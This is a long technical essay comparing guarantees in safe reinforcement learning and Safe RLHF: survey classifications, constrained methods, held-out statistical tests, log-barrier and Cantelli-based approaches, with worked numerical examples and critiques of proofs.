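Their definition uses a safety function φ(s,a), which is 1 if the program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one. For the warehouse robot, the program could compute every state that might follow an action, and approve the action only if the robot could stay safe from each of those states until the end of the episode. If the robot starts in a state with an approved action and takes only approved actions, it stays safe by the same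 induction as in model predictive shielding.

The safety check φ relies on a conformant model, one whose predictions include everything the real system might do. The model can be much simpler than reality if it predicts too many possibilities rather than too few. But if the real robot can skid further than the model predicts, φ may approve an action that ends in a collision. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe reinforcement learning cannot be applied where no such model exists.

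All three tested ways of using φ kept an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe: replacing unsafe actions, moving them to the nearest safe action, and letting the agent choose only from safe ones. Replacement performed best on average. Both systems are small and have well-understood physics, so a conformant model is easier to get for them than for a humanoid or a robot that works from camera images.

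A hard guarantee may also cover less than an outsider would expect. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the safety requirement to legal or passive safety, which doesn't count unavoidable accidents caused by other agents as violations. For example, a robot that has stopped in an aisle can still count as safe when a forklift hits it.

### Marks for training and for convergence

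Wachi and colleagues sort methods by which of seven constraints they use, then mark when each method guarantees safety. Four of the constraints each limit one quantity: the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or the expected cost at each step. The other three must hold with probability 1 and limit the total cost, the cost at each step, or the cost at each step with a limit that changes over time.

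The survey marks a method T if it guarantees safety during training and C if it guarantees safety after convergence. Of the 18 online methods listed under a limit on expected total cost, 12 have neither mark, and only one, DOPE, has a T. The survey lists public code for all 12 unmarked methods but for only two of the six marked ones. An engineer who picks a method from a popular library will therefore probably get one without a guarantee.

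Methods that learn from a fixed dataset are safe during training only because they take no actions, so a T for such a method is not evidence that the policy it produces is safe.

Wachi and colleagues also claim, in their Lemma 2, that any limit on expected total cost can be rewritten as limits on the expected cost at each step. Their proof sets each step's limit to the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, but their definition treats the limits as fixed. Suppose a robot may bump into something at most once in a two-step episode. Fixed limits that allow a policy that bumps at the first step and another that bumps at the second also allow a policy that bumps at both, so the lemma fails. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method for limits at each step also handles a limit on the total.

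### One method, several grades

The surveys grade the methods covered so far as follows. A dash means that the survey's classification doesn't mention the method.

| Method | Brunke and colleagues, main text | Brunke and colleagues, appendix: constraint satisfied | Krasowski and colleagues | Wachi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | Level I | during and after learning | soft | no mark |
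| Lyapunov methods | Level I | during and after learning | soft | – |
| Conservative safety critics | Level I | during and after learning | – | no mark |
| Recovery RL | Level I | after learning | probabilistic | no mark |
| Primal-dual methods | Level I | after learning | soft | no mark for the common deep versions, C for some others |

A table in the appendix of Brunke and colleagues' survey records whether each method enforces its constraint during learning, after it, or both. For CPO, the Lyapunov methods and conservative critics, the entries match what was proved rather than how the implementations behave. A reader who saw only the table would expect CPO to respect its limit throughout training, but in Safety Gym it exceeded the limit on almost every task even at the end of training. No theorem supports the entry for Recovery RL.

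The surveys disagree most clearly about Recovery RL. Krasowski and colleagues put it among the methods with probabilistic guarantees because it estimates the probability that an action is safe. Brunke and colleagues argue that a filter based on a learned value function can reach only Level I. They are right, because an estimated probability is a guarantee only if its error is bounded, and Recovery RL does not bound it.

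The surveys also disagree about a 2018 method by Gal Dalal and colleagues, which corrects each action using learned linear models of the constraints. Brunke and colleagues place it under encouraged safety, while Krasowski and colleagues place it under probabilistic guarantees. Wachi and colleagues give it both a T and a C, for a constraint that must hold with probability 1. That grade can be correct only if the learned models are accurate enough. Wachi and colleagues give conservative critics no mark, even though that method has a theorem, so they don't seem to apply one standard throughout.

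Grading the theorem and the program separately removes most of this confusion. The table below uses the levels of Brunke and colleagues and also lists which policies the guarantee covers.

| Method | By its theorem | As a neural implementation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | Level I, for every policy in training, up to a bounded excess | Level I, with no guarantee for any policy |
| Lyapunov methods | Level I, for every policy in training, given a feasible start | Level I, with no guarantee for any policy |
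| Conservative safety critics | Level II as the paper interprets its bound, for every policy in training | Level I, with no guarantee for any policy |
| Recovery RL | no theorem | Level I, with no guarantee for any policy |
| Primal-dual methods | Level I, for the average policy or, in some methods, the last one | Level I, for the average measured cost over training, if the multiplier stays bounded |

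Conservative critics have the highest theoretical safety level because the cost they limit is the probability of failure. Limiting the chance of failure at any point in an episode to 3% would keep the robot safe at each step with a probability of at least 97%. Primal-dual methods keep the most of their guarantee in practice, but that guarantee is about an average and doesn't cover any single policy.

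The levels grade guarantees, and all five methods in the right-hand column are at Level I. In experiments, though, one method can fail several times as often as another at the same level.

### Whether to call these methods safe

Wachi and colleagues call safe reinforcement learning "inherently a broad concept". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses "safe" broadly, and its chapter on safety covers limits on expected, probabilistic and state-wise quantities. In this usage, "safe" names the problem researchers study, much as "road safety" includes measures that prevent only some accidents.

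There is a good argument for using "safe" broadly, since lower safety costs are progress even without a proof, and accepting only proven methods would exclude most of what works when nobody has a model of the environment. For example, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SafeVLA, which applies constrained learning to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, reduced cumulative safety costs while maintaining task success. Krasowski and colleagues prefer hard guarantees but also see high potential for soft constraints where unsafe actions do no major damage.

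On the narrow view, a system is safe only if something rules out the harm. Kushwaha and Biron define a system as safe if it never enters the unsafe set from any permitted starting state. A limit on average cost can't establish that, even when all quantities are exact. Krasowski and colleagues write that "most safe RL approaches do not guarantee safety", which makes sense only if "safe RL" names a field. They keep the broad name and add "provably" for the methods that meet their standard. *Physical AI* likewise discusses constrained learning under the heading of safety, but warns that the method doesn't guarantee safety in each run and that approximation or sampling errors may push even the expected cost over its limit.

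The argument for using "safe" narrowly depends on how readers understand the word. None of these surveys asked engineers what "safe" means to them, so we don't know how often the name misleads them. But the wording of some papers encourages the stronger reading. In 2019, Chow and colleagues wrote in their introduction that all intermediate policies were safe to deploy, apart from approximation errors, and then reported a task in which every method finished over the limit.

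Using "safe" broadly is reasonable in the name of a research field, such as "safe reinforcement learning", but risky when describing a particular method. An engineer can't act on the claim that a policy is safe without knowing which quantity has a limit, which policies the limit covers, and whether the evidence is a theorem or a test.

### Safe RLHF and its average score

Language models are a good test of the label "safe". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a second learned score for harm and turned the training into a constrained optimization problem.

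Crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They also compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, and its score should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

Dai and colleagues first write the constraint that their name suggests, which is that the cost score must be at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then replace it, because this is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, and train the model to

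- maximise the average reward score
- subject to (average cost score) + d ≤ 0.

A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit. The constant d is meant to control the probability of a harmful response, but limiting the average score can't do this reliably when scores may be negative. Suppose 80% of responses are harmless and score −10, while 20% are harmful and score +5. The average is −7, so the model meets the constraint for any d up to 7.

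The warehouse robot's bumps can't cancel in this way, because no step has a negative cost. If no response could score below −B, the probability of a positive score would be at most 1 − d/B. In the example, B is 10 and d is 7, so the maximum is 30%. Dai and colleagues set no such lower bound on scores.

The score is also an estimate. In the third round of training, the cost model correctly classified 85.9% of test responses as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 74.2% of pairs. These accuracies come from a fixed test set, while training pushes the language model towards responses that the cost model scores favourably, including harmful ones whose cost it underestimates.

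The experimental results are nevertheless strong. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that provoked harmful responses. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators found the final model more helpful. They also tried seven fixed cost weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

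This supports the claim that the method made one model much less harmful on prompts of this kind, but about one response in 41 was still harmful, so it doesn't show that any particular response is harmless. Many of the prompts were designed to provoke harm, so the rate may well be lower in ordinary use, though new attacks could raise it. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds.

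Safe RLHF is a Level I method by the definitions of Brunke and colleagues. It has no theorem that could raise its grade, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF lacks a formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average constraint.

### Stronger names and stronger constraints

Later work has applied the name to quite different techniques. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor, SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning. It also proposes another, which leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates a response.

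Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) chose a stronger title, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They show that the cost model of Dai and colleagues can react to keywords. For example, it gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a harmless answer that advised calling a locksmith. They also argue that learning from comparisons can push safe responses to unsafe scores, because comparisons outnumber safety labels as the number of responses per prompt grows. But in Dai and colleagues' published training formula, each comparison comes with two safety labels, so the ratio stays the same. The two kinds of data needn't conflict either, since scores of −1, −2 and −3 rank three safe responses while keeping them all in the safe range below zero.

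Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model only on safety labels, with scores between 0 and 1. An advantage they don't mention is that, because scores can't be negative, an average of 0.05 means at most 10% of responses can score above 0.5.

They also replace the multiplier with a fixed hinge penalty, like the one in P3O. Under their theorem, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of a reward score. If rewards can be negative, the weight must instead be at least 2R/ε, because two policies can differ in reward by 2R. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,000. In practice, they use a "fixed moderate" weight chosen without information about R, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they train.

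In any case, the certificate would apply only to an average. Pandit and colleagues argue that resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, requires guarantees for each response, but they state that their own objective enforces safety only in expectation. "Certifiable" is therefore a stronger word than either their theorem or their program supports. Human evaluators did prefer their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons.

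In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their goal is stochastic dominance, which means that the new model is no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost level. This would prevent a model from lowering its average cost while making severe failures more likely. The guarantee would still be relative, so if the reference model were as harmful as Alpaca-7B, the new model could satisfy it and remain quite harmful.

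The constraint as written is weaker than dominance. The method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, adds up the gaps at the points where the new model is better, and requires the total to reach a threshold. Points where the new model is worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model's responses all cost 1, while the new model's cost 0 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest. The gaps add up to 0.95, so the new model meets a threshold of 0.9, although its worst responses cost 20 times as much as the reference model's. The method allows more weight on the highest costs, which would help. In the experiments, the trained models were less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful prompts.

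Two other successors provide theorems about training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier approaches had only empirical support, and proves convergence for two primal-dual methods. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such methods may still break the constraint during training. They require every policy the program runs to satisfy the constraint, including slightly altered copies run only to estimate gradients. Their method uses a logarithmic barrier and cautious estimates of the distance to the limit, and they prove that it meets this requirement with high probability.

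The proof assumes that we know a starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin, how scores relate to human judgments, and limits on how sharply the policy can change with its weights. The number of human judgments required grows as n⁵/ε⁷, where n is the number of weights in the policy and ε is the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with only 1,000 weights and an error of 0.1 would need about 10²² judgments. In a small language-model experiment, the method stayed within its constraints, while a primal-dual method repeatedly broke them but came closer to the best reward.

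This theorem would earn a T under Wachi and colleagues' scheme. It remains at Level I under Brunke and colleagues' scheme because each constraint still applies to an average over responses, so a model could meet the requirement throughout training and still give some users harmful answers.

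## Guarantees that include the estimation error

A safety proof can cover a neural network trained on sampled data. The easiest way is to test the finished policy on data not used to produce it, which requires no proof about the training itself. Guaranteeing the safety of every policy during training takes far more data and requires knowing in advance how sharply the cost can change when the network's weights change.

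### A test on data kept aside

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability δ (unrelated to CPO's KL step). Their algorithm then returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. They state this for return, but the same procedure works for a cost limit:

1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a larger test set. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of them in the training set.
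2. Search for a promising policy with any method, using only the training set.
3. From the test set, compute an upper bound on that policy's expected cost that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the policy. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The proof does not depend on the size of the network because the policy is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Each test episode is then an independent measurement of that policy's expected cost, and standard inequalities bound the mean of such measurements however the policy was produced. If their costs have the same range and spread, a policy with a billion weights needs no more test episodes than one with ten. A bad critic or a crude linearisation may well produce a bad candidate policy, but the test remains valid.

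The guarantee no longer holds if the search for a candidate also uses the test data. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two candidates on the same episodes can double the error probability. An engineer who gets "No Solution Found", changes a setting and tests again on the same episodes can raise the error probability in the same way.

### One test with numbers

Suppose the warehouse robot is limited to 25 bumps per episode, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the number of bumps is between 0 and 1,000. A new policy averages 18 bumps per episode over 100 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 30. The engineer sets δ to 5%.

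Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the episodes are independent and that costs stay within a known range. It gives

upper bound = sample mean + range · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) = 18 + 1,000 · √(3.00/200) ≈ 140

so the test rejects the policy. Student's t-test also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, and its upper bound is 18 + 1.66 · 30/√100, or about 23. That is under the limit, so this test accepts the same policy on the same data. An inequality that Thomas and colleagues use lies in between, because it takes account of the spread without assuming a normal distribution. The last column below assumes that the average and the spread stay the same as the number of episodes grows.

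| Test | Upper bound from 100 episodes | Verdict | Episodes needed to accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 140 | reject | about 30,600 |
| Inequality of Thomas and colleagues | 113 | reject | about 1,700 |
| Student's t-test | 23 | accept | about 50 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, this one test would take about three times as much data as a whole training run for the simpler Safety Gym robots.

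The t-test requires few resources, but its assumption can fail badly. Suppose a policy has no bumps in 97.4% of episodes and 1,000 in each of the rest. Its mean is 26, so it violates the constraint. In 30 test episodes, there is a 45% chance of seeing no bumps, in which case the t-test computes an upper bound of zero. The real error probability is therefore 45% with 30 episodes and 7% with 100, instead of the intended 5%.

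Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable assumption of this kind. In their simulations with a skewed distribution, the t-test kept its error rate at or below about 5%. But they were computing a lower bound on return, and the rare values in their distribution were high, so missing them made the bound more cautious. An upper bound on cost becomes unsafe when the sample misses rare high costs.

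### Testing a policy without running it

The test above requires the robot to drive around the warehouse for 100 episodes under a policy nobody has approved. Thomas and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling. They weight each episode recorded under an older policy by how much more likely it is under the new one. The weight is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate for the new policy, even though that policy has never run.

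However, the weights vary enormously in long episodes. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each step. The old policy picks them equally often, and the new one picks the first 55% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9, and after T steps its variance is 1.01^T − 1. That is 1.7 for 100 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. The true average weight is always 1, but estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 170 episodes of 100 steps, or 2.1 million episodes of 1,000 steps.

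Importance sampling also gives too low an estimate when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, because the recorded episodes contain no data on their consequences. An underestimate is cautious for return but dangerous for cost. A designer can make the error cautious for cost too by giving each episode a score of (1,000 − bumps)/1,000 and requiring a high average score. The missing episodes then count as zero, the worst possible score.

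Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a grid world, a standard simulated car problem, and a digital marketing problem with real data from a large company.

### What the error probability covers

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the guarantee. The error probability δ limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy, not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. Suppose 99% of the candidates are unsafe and pass 5% of the time, while the safe ones pass half the time. Then 4.95% of runs return an unsafe policy and 0.5% return a safe one. The guarantee holds for δ = 5%, yet 91% of the returned policies are unsafe. A good search method therefore still matters for safety.

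Repeating the test increases the chance of approving an unsafe policy. The 2015 paper gave a bound of 2δ on the probability of ever doing so in k rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. Keeping the total error probability to 5% over the 333 or so updates of a Safety Gym run requires a δ of 0.00015 for each update. In the numerical example, every update would then need about 4,400 fresh test episodes, even with the inequality of Thomas and colleagues. The tests would use nearly 150 times as much data as the training. In practice, this kind of test protects only the policy that someone releases.

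The guarantee also requires future conditions to resemble those in the recorded data. If someone moves the warehouse shelves after the test, the guarantee no longer applies.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) extends the approach to machine learning in general. It calls algorithms "Seldonian" if they let the user define unsafe behaviour and limit the probability of returning a solution that shows it. Versions that rely on an approximation such as the t-test are called "quasi-Seldonian".

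### A certificate for a language model's average score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds such a test to Safe RLHF, which limits the average score that a learned cost model gives to a language model's responses. To make the finished model more likely to pass, training requires the estimated mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, rather than the mean alone, to stay under a threshold τ. The researchers then score the model's responses to 4,000 held-out prompts and apply a t-test with δ at 10%. That many prompts is plenty if the scores have a standard deviation of 10, because the upper bound is then only 0.2 above the sample mean.

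The test certifies the cost model's average score, so it can't detect any harm that the cost model misses. Another problem is that this cost model is trained only on comparisons between pairs of responses, so its training depends only on the differences between scores. A second cost model that scored every response 5 points lower would fit the comparisons equally well. A language model with an average score of 3 under the first cost model would fail the test at τ = 0, but it would pass under the second. The cost model in Safe RLHF was also trained on labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe, which gave a score of zero a meaning, but the researchers left out that part of the training.

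The certificate also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose a model averages −2 on ordinary prompts and +10 on jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are 5% of the prompts, the average is −1.4 and the model is within the limit. If their share rises to 20%, the average is +0.4 and the model exceeds the limit. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave changes in the prompt mix to future work.

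The proof is mostly sound. An unsafe model can be returned only if the upper bound is below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ if the sample mean is normally distributed. The proof ends with a second conclusion, that the candidate itself is safe with probability 1 − δ. This doesn't follow, because nothing limits how often training produces an unsafe candidate, but the theorem about the returned model doesn't depend on that conclusion.

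The researchers tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. In 30 trials with the smallest, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result narrowly supports the chosen δ. But every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show how the test handles an unsafe one. In a second experiment, with one run for each of five limits, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest and the new method met all five. The strict limit used in training probably explains much of both results.

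### Safe steps with a known smoothness constant

To keep training safe, a method has to establish that a policy is safe before running it. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As et al., 2022) does this with a smoothness constant M, which limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change as the weights change. Its method, LB-SGD, adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, as IPO does. IPO's gradient steps can cross the barrier, so LB-SGD also limits the length of every step.

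Let h be the slack, meaning the limit minus the current policy's cost, and let v be the slope of the cost in the direction of the step. If the weights move a distance s, the cost rises by at most vs + ½Ms². LB-SGD requires

s ≤ h/(2|v| + √(hM))

which ensures that the step uses at most half the slack. With a slack of 4 bumps, a slope of 1 and M = 1, the longest permitted step is 1, and the cost rises by at most 1.5. Some slack is always left, so if the first policy is feasible, all later ones are too.

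In the two-route problem, IPO moved from x = 0.3 to 0.45 in one step and broke the limit of 0.4. At x = 0.3 the slack is 0.1, the slope is 1 and the cost is linear, so LB-SGD would move at most 0.05, to x = 0.35. This protection comes from the step length and would work with other objectives. The barrier keeps the policy away from the limit, where the allowed steps become tiny.

The program has only noisy estimates of the slack and the slope, so it uses a lower confidence bound for the slack and an upper one for the slope, with error probabilities small enough for the guarantee to cover the whole run. Usmanova and colleagues prove that every policy the method runs is feasible with high probability. With too little data, the lower bound on the slack falls to zero and training stops. A shortage of data therefore lowers the reward, much as it does when the held-out test returns "No Solution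 Found".

The method needs a lot of data. Near the limit, the barrier becomes so sensitive to noise that halving the slack requires about 16 times as many episodes per update. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ measurements to reach a point where, within an error of ε, no small change in the weights helps. For an ε of 0.1, that is ten million before constants, one of which is at least 24⁴, or about 330,000. If the program can measure costs and rewards but not their gradients, the number of measurements also grows with the square of the number of weights.

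The proof also assumes a starting policy with a known margin, unbiased measurements with a known noise level, and a known M. Nobody knows M for the true cost of a typical neural policy, and a wrong value removes the protection. If the true M in the example with a slack of 4 were 9 instead of 1, a step of length 1 could raise the cost by 5.5, putting it 1.5 over the limit.

*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, correctly presents the guarantee as conditional on these assumptions. It also lists as an advantage that LB-SGD needs no explicit model of the constraint. This is true, but anyone who knows M already knows a good deal about the constraint.

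Usmanova and colleagues first tested LB-SGD on small mathematical problems with up to 20 variables. They then used it in Safety Gym to train a policy with about 588,400 weights that worked from camera images. To get a safe starting policy, they trained the robot to reach a large goal area before switching to a smaller one. With all three robots and five seeds each, LB-SGD kept the cost under the limit after the switch but earned slightly less reward than a multiplier method, whose cost rose rapidly.

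The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, as Usmanova and colleagues largely acknowledge. The estimates were biased because they came from a learned model of the environment. The researchers argue that the smoothness assumption still holds because their networks use a smooth activation function. This makes the learned approximation of the cost smooth, but it doesn't provide a value for M or make the true cost smooth.

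### Smoothness constants estimated from samples

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* presents a method intended to work without known constants. The method starts from a backup controller already proved safe and adds a neural network that initially outputs zero, so the first policy behaves exactly like the backup. Each update takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects it onto the weight changes that the smoothness constants permit. The projection considers only combinations of recent updates, so the computation needed to solve it doesn't depend on the number of weights.

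The theorem that every policy is safe requires large enough constants. The program at first uses the steepest slope among the samples, which can be far too low. For example, if the cost is 10x² for a weight x, the slope between samples at 0 and 0.1 is 1, but the correct smoothness constant is 20.

The program compensates by testing each projected policy before keeping it. If the policy breaks a constraint, the program raises the constants and tries again. It never keeps a policy that failed the test, however wrong the constants were, so in effect the safety comes from the test. The test covers a finite set of hand-picked scenarios. Because these aren't a random sample, the results don't support a confidence bound for other situations.

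The program also has to run a candidate to find out whether it is unsafe. It even evaluates each raw gradient step before projecting it. These runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they could cause the accidents that the constants were supposed to prevent.

The method was tested on two small problems. In the first, a network had to fit a curve and keep its output within limits, which the program checked at 64 points. In the second, a policy controlled the position and speed of a simple simulated object while learning from a deliberately harmful expert. The learned policies did not follow the harmful part of the training signal and stayed safe in the checks. Both problems are much smaller than controlling a robot with dozens of sensor readings.

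### A limit on bad episodes, with estimated moments

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds d, which an expected-cost limit leaves open. For a policy with mean cost μ below d and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²)

whatever the distribution of costs. The method, now named Canary, requires the right side to be at most a chosen probability ε. For an ε of 2%, the limit has to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, which costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, has a standard deviation of 30. With a limit of 25, its Cantelli bound is 80%, so Canary would reject it. With the same mean of 10, the standard deviation could be at most 2.1.

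Canary builds on CPO, whose forecasts only work for a cost that adds up step by step. The variance depends on the square of the total cost, which also adds up this way. Each step adds its own cost squared, plus twice its cost times the total so far. Canary therefore gives the policy the running total as an extra input.

The theorem assumes that the mean, the variance and the advantages are exact, and the researchers state that their bound omits estimation error. The program uses averages from sampled episodes, so a batch that misses a policy's rare disasters makes the mean and the variance look too small. The theorem's bound on violations also contains CPO's factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The experiments don't discount costs (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite.

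Canary nevertheless did well in experiments on a simulated ant with a limited battery, a navigation task and a small grid world, with an ε of 2% and 30 runs each. A run counted as safe if at most 2% of episodes in the second half of training exceeded the limit. In the three environments, 100%, 87% and 87% of Canary's runs were safe, compared with 0%, 0% and 7% for a version of CPO that directly limits the share of bad episodes. But Canary earned less reward, averaging 81 for the ant compared with 203 under CPO. The safety measure also averages over many policies, so a safe run may still contain unsafe ones.

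On the ant and navigation tasks, all of Canary's runs ended up violating the Cantelli constraint. The constraint requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean, but it was typically about six above for the ant and five for the navigation robot. Most of these policies still kept the true probability of exceeding the limit under 2%, because Cantelli's inequality is much stricter than necessary for most distributions. Assuming a normal distribution would have underestimated the share of bad episodes by a factor of two million for the ant and 30,000 for the navigation robot.

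An engineer could still get a valid guarantee for Canary's final policy by applying the held-out test to the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 2%, the engineer would need to run 149 fresh episodes with none over the limit. The ant exceeded its limit in about 0.2% of episodes, and a policy with that rate would have a 74% chance of passing.
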